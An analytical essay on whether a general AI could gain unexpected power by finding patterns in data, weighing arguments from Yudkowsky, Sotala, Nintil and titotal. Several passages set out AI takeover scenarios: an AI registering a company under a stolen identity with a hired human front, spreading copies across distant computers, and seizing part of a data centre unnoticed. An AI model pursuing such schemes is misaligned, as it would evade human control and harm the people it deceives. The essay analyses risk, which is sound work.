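# Whether a General AI Could Gain Unexpected Power by Finding Patterns in Data

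## Patterns, prediction and general systems

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program acquires its abilities from data rather than from instructions written line by line by a programmer. The program finds regularities in a large number of examples and applies them to new cases. Spam filters and the language models behind today's chatbots work this way.

The method has raised a particular worry about catastrophe. People who know how something works can often do things with it that others cannot. A machine much better than people at finding patterns might therefore discover laws, or predict events and human behaviour, and gain power that its makers did not foresee and cannot contain. Judging this argument requires a fairly exact idea of what patterns are and how current systems find them.

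### One sequence, two rules

A pattern, or regularity, is a feature of data that lets an observer predict some of the data, or describe it more briefly, from the rest. The same data can fit more than one pattern. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 fit at least two rules. Almost everyone sees doubling and expects 32 next. The other rule counts the pieces into which a disc is cut when straight lines join every pair of points marked on its edge, with the points placed so that no three lines cross at one spot. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, but six points give 31. For the seventh, eighth and tenth terms, doubling gives 64, 128 and 512, while the disc rule gives 57, 99 and 256.

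Inferring a general rule from particular observations is induction, and five numbers cannot settle which rule produced them. Nor could five hundred, strictly speaking, because it is always possible to write down a rule that agrees with everything so far and then goes its own way. A learner gets past this only by leaning towards some rules before it sees the data. Researchers call that leaning inductive bias: the kinds of rule a learner favours when the data fit many. People lean towards doubling because it is simple and familiar. A neural network has leanings too, which come from its structure and from the way its developers train it, and they need not coincide with human ones. (The theoretical extreme is Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal of prediction that weighs every computable explanation by its brevity.)

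A machine could outdo people at induction simply by having more data. For example, someone who has seen only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 might infer that each term doubles, which a sixth term of 31 would rule out. A machine could also try rules that would not occur to a person, though a learner that favors unusual rules can be confidently wrong where people are right.

### Predicting is compressing

The definition of a pattern includes both prediction and brief description because they amount to the same skill. Anyone who knows the doubling rule can describe the first thousand terms in one short sentence. Most data are less predictable, and a predictor can at best assign probabilities to what comes next. Information theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948, relates these probabilities to the length of a description. If a predictor gives probability *p* to the symbol that then appears,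 an ideal code needs −log₂ *p* bits to record it, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A symbol with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10.

Better predictions make compressed files shorter. Suppose a learner puts 90% on 32 as the sixth term and 5% on 31. Recording a 32 would then take about 0.15 bits, and recording a 31 about 4.3. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that adding up these bits over a whole file gives the length of the compressed file, and that practical coding methods come within a couple of bits of this total.

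In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used the predictions of Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, to compress a gigabyte of image patches and a gigabyte of recorded speech. The images shrank to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, a format designed for sound, reduced the speech to 30.3%. Much smaller networks that the team trained only on Wikipedia text roughly doubled the size of the images.

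The result leaves out the size of the model. With that included, one gigabyte of text compressed by Llama 2, another large language model, takes up fourteen gigabytes. Chinchilla also processed the data in chunks of about two thousand bytes and could draw only on the current chunk. Its training on text probably helped it compress sound by giving it a general ability to find regularities in new data, more than by teaching it anything about sound. No method compressed random data, which take many bits to record but contain nothing to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a separate measure, epiplexity, for the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

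### How a language model learns, and how it comes to act

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its core is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, or weight. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers start with random weights and run the network over an enormous body of text. At each position, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights very slightly to make that token more probable. Pretraining consists of repeating this step a vast number of times.

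Raschka (2026) gives an example in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. If a model is given "I really like" and assigns a probability of 0.25 to the next word, "chocolate", the negative natural logarithm of that probability is about 1.39. The average of these values over a text is the model's loss, also called log-perplexity. Apart from the choice of logarithm, the loss is the length per token of the text when compressed using the model, so training a language model means training a compressor. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes this as the core of modern AI and says the field's many other techniques mostly use what the compressor has already learned.

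Learning to predict the next token can teach a model more than which words tend to appear together. For example, some training text contains strings like "17 × 24 =", and storing the answer to every such problem takes far more room than storing a procedure for multiplying. Training that rewards good prediction therefore indirectly rewards learning the procedure. This is a reason to expect that networks will sometimes learn it, but a network may instead learn a patchwork of shortcuts that works on the common cases.

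Language models have recently been improving quickly at prediction. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. The sample is small, and some of the acceleration could be an artefact of measurement, though Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Mowshowitz also finds it odd that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, predict about equally well. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between those two models came from work done after pretraining.

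Much of what they did was reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that this works best where answers are clearly right or wrong; human ratings can cover messier tasks but do not scale as well. Reinforcement learning contributed a great deal to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Pachocki doubts that pretraining and reinforcement learning are really separate stages, because the reasoning builds on what the model learned in pretraining. However, pretraining rewards a model for matching what people wrote, while scoring results rewards any method that works, including methods that no person has ever written down.

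Developers can then turn the model into an agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, by wrapping it in ordinary software called a harness. The model outputs a command, such as one to search the web or run a program. The harness executes the command and adds the result to the text that the model receives, and the model outputs its next command. The network still produces one token after another, but some of the tokens now trigger actions. In Raschka's summary, pretraining equips the model with knowledge, later training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge.

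### Narrow and general systems

A narrow system is an AI built and trained for one kind of task, such as playing Go or predicting the shapes of proteins. A general system handles many kinds of task, including ones it wasn't specifically trained for. The boundary is not always clear. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the protein model AlphaFold as an example of superhuman skill in a single domain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, counts the later AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to a variety of tasks, including predicting how proteins interact. But all of those tasks concern molecules, and the argument about power depends on combining knowledge from different domains, so for that purpose AlphaFold counts as narrow.

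Generality also comes in degrees. Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" for a system about as able as the median person at most cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" for one that beats large groups of experts at virtually all of them. To count as superintelligent, a system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Real systems fit neither label neatly, because they are far better than people at some things and worse at others. But as Pachocki (2026) points out in *An Alien Mind*, an AI can become very useful or very dangerous without exceeding every human ability, as long as it exceeds enough of them.

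By late 2026 general systems do work that until recently only specialists could do. They operate computers, collaborate with people and with each other, and carry out research projects. Genewein and colleagues list some of the year's results. AI systems proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid acted on by an outside force, can blow up in finite time. They also proposed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the speed-ups quantum computers can offer, and wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Their remaining weaknesses include learning continually after training, handling very long contexts and planning robustly.

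### Explanation, capability and power

A good prediction does not require an explanation. If you take the differences between neighbouring circle numbers, then the differences of those, and so on four times in all, the last row is all ones. Anyone who notices this can extend the sequence indefinitely without knowing why it works. It works because each new line adds one piece to the disc, plus one more for every line it crosses, and each crossing belongs to exactly one set of four points. Six points give 15 lines and 15 crossings, which together with the original disc make 31 pieces.

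The difference shows when the question changes. If the six points are spaced evenly, the count drops to 30. This can't be seen from the table of differences, but someone who has the explanation can see that three of the lines now meet at the centre, so the small piece between them has vanished. Proposing an explanation like this, from which the observations would follow, is called abduction, and it may involve new concepts. A system has a world model if it has an internal representation of a domain that it can use to answer new questions like the one about evenly spaced points.

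Even a full explanation does not by itself give a system power. Capability is what a system can do when given a task, while power is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world against the resistance of others. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person but has no power beyond the board, and plenty of officeholders have great power but ordinary abilities. Finding the Linux flaws was a capability, and it helped the machines' owners because the system also drafted repairs. Anyone who used the same list to take over computers against their owners' wishes would have gained power.

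Genewein and colleagues stress that even a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Experiments on living organisms or economies can go no faster than the real processes unless a simulation is precise enough to replace them, and building things takes time, energy and materials. But they concede that it is hard to tell from these limits which particular feats would be impossible.

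### Two senses of "unexpected"

An ability can be unforeseen, meaning that the system's developers did not predict it. It can also be opaque, meaning that people cannot work out how it works, even after it has appeared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both among the reasons the risks of general systems are hard to manage.

The training process can lead to both surprise and opacity. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed", and large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Within limits, developers can forecast how performance will improve as they add computing power, but it is harder to forecast which abilities will appear at which level of loss. When OpenAI published its record, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of catastrophe from AI, remarked that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would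 fall where" on the scale. Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside a trained network, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but Pachocki says they still cannot describe what the network does as a whole in a way that people can fully understand.

An ability can be unforeseen without being opaque, and vice versa. A proof that nobody expected may be easy to follow once it is written down. Developers may fully expect the next model to write better code and still be unable to explain how its weights produce the improvement. They can study and respond to an unforeseen ability if it is readable, and they can at least test for an opaque ability they expect, or withhold it. An ability that is both unforeseen and opaque is the hardest to handle, because developers would have no test ready for it and, after finding it by chance, could not easily tell how far it extended.

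## The argument from pattern-finding to power

People who fear abilities that are both unforeseen and opaque usually worry that one side will know something the other does not and use it to get its way. One small-scale example comes from Jamaica, where by February 1504 Christopher Columbus and his crew had been living for months on two wrecked ships and the islanders had stopped bringing them food. According to his son's account, Columbus found a coming lunar eclipse in an almanac and told the islanders that God would darken the moon to punish them. When the eclipse came, they promised to feed the crew again.

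Astronomers needed many centuries of observations to find the pattern in eclipses. They drew up the almanac for Europe, but it also worked in the Caribbean once Columbus allowed for the difference in local time. Defenders of the argument expect a general AI to do something similar, except that it would find the pattern itself and nobody else would have its predictions. Eclipses are a favourable example, because the moon's motion is far more regular than most of what people compete over.

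### Rules, consequences and plans

"Intelligence" is a vague word, so some defenders replace it with three more specific skills: finding the rules behind observations, working out what follows from those rules, and planning. They then ask what a machine could do if it were far better than any person at all three.

Natural selection is a good example of a rule. Breeders had known for thousands of years that puppies take after their parents, and naturalists had long noticed how well animals suit their surroundings. Charles Darwin used the first fact to explain the second. Animals that happen to suit their surroundings better leave more offspring, which tend to inherit the advantage. This was partly abduction, because natural selection was a new concept. But much of the evidence was old, so a better rule-finder might have reached the theory much sooner. Defenders think that existing data probably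 contain other rules as important as this one, especially in biology and psychology, where people have found fewer exact laws than in physics.

Working out the consequences of known rules can be just as productive. Natural selection explains, for example, why so many species have about as many males as females. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so if females are scarce, the average female has more offspring than the average male. Parents who tend to produce daughters then have more grandchildren, and the tendency spreads until females are no longer scarce. The same reasoning works in reverse if males are scarce. Someone who knows the theory can expect roughly equal numbers in a species that nobody has counted. A machine that could follow such chains of reasoning further than people can might learn a lot from rules already known.

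The third skill, planning, is a search for a series of actions predicted to achieve the goal. It depends on the other two, because a planner with a poor world model will choose actions that don't work. Since even an excellent world model changes nothing unless someone acts on it, defenders of the argument worry about a system that has such a model and can also plan. They add that people could not foresee every step of a superhuman plan, since anyone who could would be able to plan as well as the machine.

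Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a blog essay on AI risk, discusses this last idea, which Yudkowsky calls Vingean uncertainty. Someone playing AlphaGo can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. A more worrying case is a person in the tenth century trying to list every way to cool a room. They would not list air conditioning, and might not even recognise an air conditioner if they saw one. Such surprises are most likely where people do not know the rules.

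Nintil considers it "exceedingly unlikely that there are big regularities waiting to be exploited", because people now know roughly what the laws of physics are. Nintil expects such surprises mainly in software and games, where one thing strictly determines the next. The spyware Pegasus, for example, took over phones by building a working computer out of the instructions in an old image format.

People already know all the rules of software, so they are surprised by consequences that nobody had worked out. An air conditioner would surprise a tenth-century observer because it relies on a rule that nobody had found yet. A good knowledge of physics doesn't rule out this second kind of surprise. Physicists could have known every law of motion without suspecting natural selection, even though it breaks no physical law. So the question is whether biology, psychology or economics still contain large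 undiscovered regularities of this kind, and we can't answer it from the laws of physics.

### How much room there is above people

Even if undiscovered patterns exist, people might already predict almost as well as any predictor can. The gap between human performance on a task and the best possible performance is called headroom. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala tries to judge how large it is, treating intelligence as the ability to learn, from few observations, which actions will best further one's goals.

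Sotala first considers the objection that small errors in a forecast grow with time, and that looking further ahead can require exponentially more measurements and computing power. Weather forecasts deteriorate in this way, and forecasts about societies may too. If so, extra intelligence would bring little benefit past some point. Sotala accepts that the limits are real but replies that the objection does not show that people are anywhere near them.

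Sotala looks at human experts to see where a machine might improve on people, and separates pattern recognition from mental simulation. The psychologist Gary Klein described a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire, with little effect. The room was also hotter and quieter than it should have been. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement that nobody had known about. Years of experience had given the lieutenant a pattern for kitchen fires, and this fire did not fit it, though the lieutenant at first credited extrasensory perception.

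Experts use simulation to work out what will happen next in an unfamiliar situation. According to Klein, people can handle only about three causes and six steps in their heads. One professor used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict, fairly accurately, how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. The professor's main mistake was expecting the government to close unproductive factories as ruthlessly as it had promised.

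Sotala says that computer models can already handle tens of thousands of variables, and that an AI could investigate many possible causes at once. It could also correct an explicit model, for instance by adding governments' caution as a fourth factor. Based on forecasting contests, Sotala thinks modest improvements of this kind can make predictions considerably better. But a system can do little with ten thousand variables if it does not know how they affect one another. Sotala notes that simulation depends on patterns, so simulation and pattern-finding have to improve together.

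Sotala expects room for improvement beyond human intelligence mainly because the human brain has biological limits. The width of the birth canal restricts its size, and it uses a lot of energy and sends signals slowly. These limits have nothing to do with how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits ran out exactly where the limits lie.

Sotala also cites a long-running study of exceptionally able young Americans. About 1% of the general population earns a doctorate, compared with 20% of the lowest quarter of the top 1% by ability and 32% of the highest quarter. For patents, the corresponding figures were 1%, 3.8% and 7.5%, and the figure was 19% in a group selected at one in 10,000. So the benefits of greater ability do not seem to stop within the human range. The study is weaker evidence about ability beyond that range, and able children may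 also have had better opportunities.

A machine would need feedback to learn, but not necessarily long experience in the world. Chess players improve by guessing a grandmaster's next move in an old game and then looking it up, and an AI could similarly test its predictions on recorded conversations. Sotala thinks mathematics and software security would need even less contact with the outside world, whereas physics would probably need new experiments. The paper suggested that combining theorem provers with learned intuition might eventually lead to superhuman mathematics. The AI proofs of 2026 support that forecast.

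Sotala accepts that no system could make a single plan for taking over the world that allowed for every possibility. But good chess players win by responding better than their opponents as the game develops, without planning the whole game at the first move. Sotala sees a reasonable chance that AI could win this way in many domains. In a draft of the paper, Sotala (2016) called a takeover within days or weeks plausible. After review, Sotala removed this claim and wrote only that a rapid gain in real-world capabilities cannot be ruled out.

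The blogger Curtis Yarvin argues, by contrast, that there is little headroom, because the most useful patterns are also the simplest and people have already found most of them. Nintil largely agrees. Yarvin compares a cat with an IQ of 14, a person with an IQ of 140, and a machine with an IQ of 14,000. He says the person understands addition much better than the cat, but the machine would understand it hardly any better than the person.

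Addition is a convenient example because people have already mastered it, which leaves no room for improvement. Protein folding would give the opposite impression, since AlphaFold can predict shapes that no person could work out by thinking, as Nintil's own essay says. A pattern's simplicity can also depend on who is looking for it. Yarvin's generalisation may hold for everyday life but not for the sciences.

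Gains in accuracy can also shrink without the resulting gains in power shrinking. Someone who predicts even-money bets correctly 51% of the time does barely better than a coin flip on any one bet, but has about a 98% chance of finishing ahead over 10,000 independent bets of equal size. Gwern Branwen, another blogger, makes this point about investors and Go players, who can win a great deal with a slight edge. The argument is weaker for a gamble that a system can take only once, such as an attempt to seize control of a country.

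### Six premises

The full argument is longer than "a better pattern-finder would be more powerful". It has six premises:

1. **Missed patterns.** Data hold usable patterns that people have missed and a machine can extract.
2. **Carry-over.** What the machine learns on one task or body of data helps it to succeed at others.
3. **Predictability.** The parts of the world that matter for power are predictable enough for better predictions to be worth having.
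4. **Action.** The machine, or someone using it, turns the predictions into plans and carries them out.
5. **Great power.** Those actions bring about major outcomes even when other people resist.
6. **Failure to foresee or contain.** The developers do not see this coming, or cannot stop it when it does.

The eclipse in Jamaica shows how easily the argument can fail when one premise is missing. Columbus would have gained nothing from his prediction if the islanders had owned an almanac, and he would have had no reason to use it if his crew had not needed food from anyone.

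The last premise combines a failure to foresee an ability with a failure to contain it. Failure to contain the power makes it dangerous, while failure to foresee it makes it unexpected and leaves less time to prepare. Developers may still be able to switch off a system whose ability they did not foresee, while those who foresaw it perfectly may be unable to, or may decide that the profits are worth the risk. A catastrophe also requires that the system or its users do something terrible with the power. Nintil assumes this by giving its imaginary AI the goal of making Earth uninhabitable. Other defenders expect a harmless-sounding goal to bring the machine into conflict with people over resources.

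An argument that depends on six premises can be much less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26%. But this kind of calculation can also make the argument look weaker than it is. If the first five premises were true, a machine would already be outwitting people, so failure to contain it would be a good deal more likely than it seems today. Each premise can also be true to a greater or lesser degree, and the degree the argument requires depends on what it is meant to prove.

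### Strong, moderate and weak versions

In the strong version of the argument, a superhuman system learns nearly everything from very little data. It would discover natural selection in perhaps a week and guess what was troubling someone after watching their face for a few minutes. It would predict whatever its opponents tried. In the moderate version, the system has large advantages in some domains and ordinary abilities, or none, in others. It makes mistakes but corrects them faster or better than its opponents do. In the weak version, general systems will only acquire some abilities that surprise their developers.

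| Premise | Strong version | Moderate version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Missed patterns | Nearly everywhere, and visible in little data | In some important domains, given enough data | In at least a few places |
| 2. Carry-over | To almost any problem | To related problems and some distant ones | To a few tasks the developers did not have in mind |
| 3. Predictability | People and societies, in detail | Enough for an edge, with frequent correction | Not needed |
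| 4. Action | Long plans that allow for every response | Short plans, revised as events unfold | Not needed |
| 5. Great power | Over all human opposition | Over opponents in the domains where it has an edge | Not needed |
| 6. Failure to foresee or contain | Follows almost automatically | Needs separate evidence | Failure to foresee only |

People on both sides sometimes argue about one version using evidence that applies to another. A model that unexpectedly learns to translate a rare language is evidence for the weak version, but it is little evidence about whether anyone can predict a revolution. Critics often point out that no computer could simulate the world atom by atom, which is a good objection to the strong version. But a chess player can win without simulating the opponent's brain, so the objection does little to refute the moderate version, which is close to what Sotala defends.

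The weak version is the easiest to support, but it does not describe a catastrophe. An ability can surprise an AI's developers and still be harmless, or useful only to them. The moderate version matters most for the argument about catastrophic risk because it relies on much weaker assumptions about the world than the strong version, yet still ends with an AI holding power that people might be unable to take back.

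### Power without new insight

A general AI might also become powerful without discovering anything that people don't know. Nintil describes such an AI, assuming that no remaining scientific discovery would radically strengthen it, that it persuades people no better than the best human con artist, and that it can improve itself only slightly. The essay concludes that the AI's speed, memory and superior planning could still be enough to threaten humanity.

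The essay's main illustration is a company like Google, whose staff lose a lot of time to meetings and can each remember only a small part of what the company knows. If they could share thoughts directly, remember everything and think a hundred times faster, they could do a year's thinking in less than four days. Nintil believes that such an organisation could endanger humanity given enough time, even though its members had no ideas beyond human reach. An AI might come close to this by running many copies of itself that share information and pursue the same goal.

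In one of the essay's scenarios, an AI uses a stolen identity to register a company online, then hires a person to represent it. The AI explains that the founder is a reclusive engineer who never meets anyone. The company builds robots until it can run its factories without people. Each step is easy to understand, and human criminals have done similar things with shell companies. The AI's advantage is that it can pursue many such schemes at once without getting tired or losing track.

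This route largely avoids the premise about missed patterns. It needs only the kind of carry-over that people already manage, and a world as predictable as human planners already find it. It still needs the premises about action, power and containment, which are not easy to satisfy. Nintil notes that without exotic technology the AI would depend on human helpers until it had enough robots. The essay also predicts that the largest models will run only in big data centres, which their owners could secure. Carl Shulman, who reviewed a draft, replied that spreading a model across distant computers is more practical than Nintil suggested, and that an AI might seize part of a data centre without the owners noticing.

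The advantages in Nintil's essay overlap with pattern-finding. The essay defines its AI as having a world model "vastly more accurate" than a person's in the domains that matter, and superior planning usually depends on superior prediction. Only speed, memory and the number of copies don't require new insight, and even memory can lead to it. The essay's author once guessed at a link between two biological molecules after remembering separate facts about them, then found that a recent paper had confirmed it. A system that remembered every published paper could make many more such connections.

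One test of an impressive AI result is whether skilled people could have achieved it with enough time. People could probably have found most of the flaws that AI systems found in Linux if they had enough years, so this success is better evidence for the power of speed than for hidden patterns. AlphaFold's predictions are different, because a person could not have made them through unaided thought, even with extra years. The distinction also matters to defenders. If an AI is only fast and running in many copies, they can look for known methods of attack used on a new scale, but they may not recognise an attack based on a pattern that nobody else knows.

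## How much a body of data can reveal

A system can exploit a pattern nobody else knows only if the pattern is in its data. Even a perfect reasoner cannot learn everything from finite data, and a reasoner with finite computing power can learn less. Yudkowsky and others who expect a lot from superhuman pattern-finding think both of these theoretical limits are far above what scientists now achieve.

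### A message from the stars

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place in a world where the average person has an IQ of 140. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one star every second, at intervals that look regular only from Earth. Astronomers record each change as a bit. When the changes stop after about seven weeks, they have 4,194,304 bits. Ten years later a second message of the same kind arrives.

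Nobody explains the code, but physicists and cryptographers notice that the bits roughly repeat at regular intervals, which suggests a grid. Some suspect that the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. The second picture supports this, because small movements of the supposed objects would explain how it differs from the first. The third shows how the movements are changing, and the researchers have to make a major revision to their theory. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

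The senders turn out to be slow, rather dim creatures who are probably running our universe as a simulation. Humanity learns how they think, gets onto their internet and tricks one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. This takes humanity half a billion years, but only three days pass for the senders. The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the senders for its makers.

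Yudkowsky then claims that in the real world, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, by the third frame. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", but the system would be considering it. Three frames are the minimum for seeing acceleration, since two show only speed. He argues that the laws of physics are not very complicated, and that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces long before Einstein needed it.

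The story makes a fair point about thinking time. Its characters spend ten years on each picture, while a person who sees an apple fall hardly thinks about it. But Yudkowsky chose to put enough clues in the pictures to solve the puzzle, and footage from a real webcam might not contain enough.

### Thirty bits for one in a billion

The claim rests partly on arithmetic. If all hypotheses start out equally likely, the answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question rules out half of them and so provides one bit of information. Thirty such answers reduce a billion hypotheses to about one, because 2³⁰ is roughly 1.07 billion. Yudkowsky's essay *Einstein's Arrogance* gives the example of 100 million hypotheses, which take about 27 bits to narrow down to one. A test that supplied only 20 bits would leave about a hundred.

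On average, a bit of data can at most halve the set of theories an observer is still considering. A bit that repeats an earlier one rules out nothing new, and neither does a bit unrelated to the question. The size of a webcam's output can therefore overstate how much it reveals. An uncompressed picture of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel, takes up about 7.4 million bits, so three frames take up about 22 million. That would be plenty to pick out any theory whose equations fit on a page if enough of those bits were new and relevant.

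*Einstein's Arrogance* uses the arithmetic to argue that a famous remark of Einstein's was less arrogant than it sounds. In 1919 a journalist asked him what he would do if observations of an eclipse contradicted general relativity, and he replied that he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky argues that there are so many possible equations that Einstein could hardly have found the right ones by luck. He must already have had enough evidence to single them out, and therefore probably enough to be confident in them.

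Some of that evidence was old. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. This was a clue to an undiscovered law, as the premise about missed patterns requires, and nobody could explain it correctly until general relativity did 56 years later. But Le Verrier had a reasonable explanation, an unseen planet, because he had predicted the existence of Neptune from similar oddities in the orbit of Uranus. The figures for Mercury's orbit were not enough to show that the explanation that had worked for Uranus was wrong for Mercury.

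### The ideal predictor

Hypotheses are rarely equally likely at the start. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction, sets their starting weights by a general rule that favors shorter explanations. It treats every hypothesis as a computer program that outputs data, and gives a program of length L bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ. It discards programs whose output contradicts the data, then combines the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights to predict the next symbol. A program 30 bits longer than another starts with about a billionth of the other's weight, so it needs 30 bits of evidence to make the two equally likely.

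Program length is a good measure of simplicity because a short program can produce a regular object. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) compares two numbers of a thousand digits each. A short program can print a thousand 9s, but a program that prints a thousand random digits has to contain practically all of them. Mathematicians call the length of the shortest program that produces an object its Kolmogorov complexity.

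The method guarantees a limit on the predictor's mistakes, as Leike explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). If an L-bit program produces the data, the data never rule that program out, so the predictor always gives the true sequence a total probability of at least 2⁻ᴸ. Each time the predictor guesses wrongly, it must have given the right symbol a probability of at most one half, which at least halves the total. This can happen at most L times without the total falling below 2⁻ᴸ. So a predictor facing a thousand-bit rule makes at most a thousand mistakes, even if the sequence goes on forever.

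The guarantee implies less about webcams than it seems to. The program has to produce the entire stream of pixels, which depends on the lawn, the lens and the light as well as on gravity. A law may take a few thousand bits to write down, while the scene takes millions. The guarantee also doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen. A predictor could get every frame of a falling apple right and make its first mistake years later, when someone points the camera at Mercury.

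The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that for any string, however complicated, someone could design a language that describes it in one bit. They regard such languages as unnatural and argue that the choice among natural ones makes little difference, because a short program can translate between them. The choice stops mattering with enough data, but Leike points out that the difference can be large enough to rule out any guarantee after a fixed amount of data, and three frames are very little data.

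The choice affects the apple example. Einstein's equations fit on one line for a reader who already knows the geometry of curved spaces. Newton's law looks simpler to most people, but it assumes ordinary flat geometry. A machine that had long studied pure mathematics might rank the two theories differently.

### Three frames of a falling apple

In 2023 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, wrote a reply titled *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* It concedes that from two pictures of a slightly rotated apple, a superintelligence could work out that there are objects and that space has three dimensions, since the middle of the apple shifts more than its edges. With a third picture, the superintelligence could begin to think about acceleration. Each of these steps rules out an enormous number of possible worlds.

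But the gains shrink quickly. Once the system has detected that the apple is speeding up steadily, it can predict the twenty-first frame almost perfectly from the first twenty, so that frame adds almost no information. Extra pixels do not necessarily help either. titotal points out that with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera records little more than a toy camera.

Many theories also fit the frames equally well. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be in a spaceship accelerating upwards. To arrive at Newton's law, the system would have to suppose that an object outside the picture, some 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple, is pulling it down. Solomonoff's weights make the problem worse because they favour shorter theories. The rule "everything speeds up downwards at the same fixed rate" is shorter than Newton's theory or Einstein's, and it predicts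 the same pixels. If it is 100 bits shorter, the other theories start with less than a trillionth of a trillionth of its weight, and the frames never change that ratio.

Under Newton's law of gravitation, two apples attract each other, but apples falling side by side don't visibly draw together, so they even seem to be evidence against the law. The force between them is Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is about 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in SI units. For two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart, the force is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. Dividing this by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared.

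titotal gives an acceleration about ten times too small, apparently after forgetting to divide by the mass. The post therefore says that the apples would take five days to meet in empty space, when they would take a little over one. The slip does not affect the conclusion. In ten seconds each apple would move 1.3 nanometres, about a dozen times the width of a hydrogen atom. If the picture is a metre wide and a thousand pixels across, that is about a millionth of a pixel. A gentle breeze pushes an apple with some 0.02 newtons, seven billion times the force of attraction.

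The camera's footage could not show how gravity changes with distance either. Gravity is only about three parts in ten million stronger at the bottom of a one-metre fall than at the top. Relativity's corrections to Newton at the Earth's surface are smaller still, around one part in a billion. Astronomers had to look elsewhere for effects they could measure. Mercury's orbit turns by roughly 40 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and the Sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds.

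titotal concludes that intelligence cannot replace observations that are fit for the purpose. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Nobody could carry out such an experiment by accident while filming an orchard. As an account of what three frames could confirm, this seems right.

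### Considering a theory and confirming it

Yudkowsky claimed only that the system would consider general relativity. titotal mentions this weaker reading but sets it aside, because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations without having deduced anything. The weaker claim is trivially true of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which gives some weight to every computable theory before the first frame arrives. The claim is more interesting for a real machine, which has to choose which theories to spend time on.

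titotal's spaceship example supports Yudkowsky's argument. Einstein began developing general relativity from the idea that a person in a closed box could not tell gravity from acceleration. This is true only because all objects fall at the same rate, which a video of two falling apples roughly shows. So a machine with plenty of time and mathematical knowledge might well include curved spacetime in its list of possible theories, along with a great many wrong theories that fit the frames equally well. The list would become useful once the machine could get better observations, because the machine could use it to choose which measurements to make. For example, someone who already suspects that mass bends light knows to photograph the stars near the sun during an eclipse.

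As titotal acknowledges, no real AI would start from only three frames. Current systems start with a vast library of human writing. Rathmanner and Hutter define a conditional version of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object when the program can also consult other information. A long and complicated sequence has very low conditional complexity if the library contains a copy, because a short program can look it up. A model that has read physics textbooks can specify general relativity in two words, and it would learn a good deal about which kind of world it was in from even a few frames of an apple.

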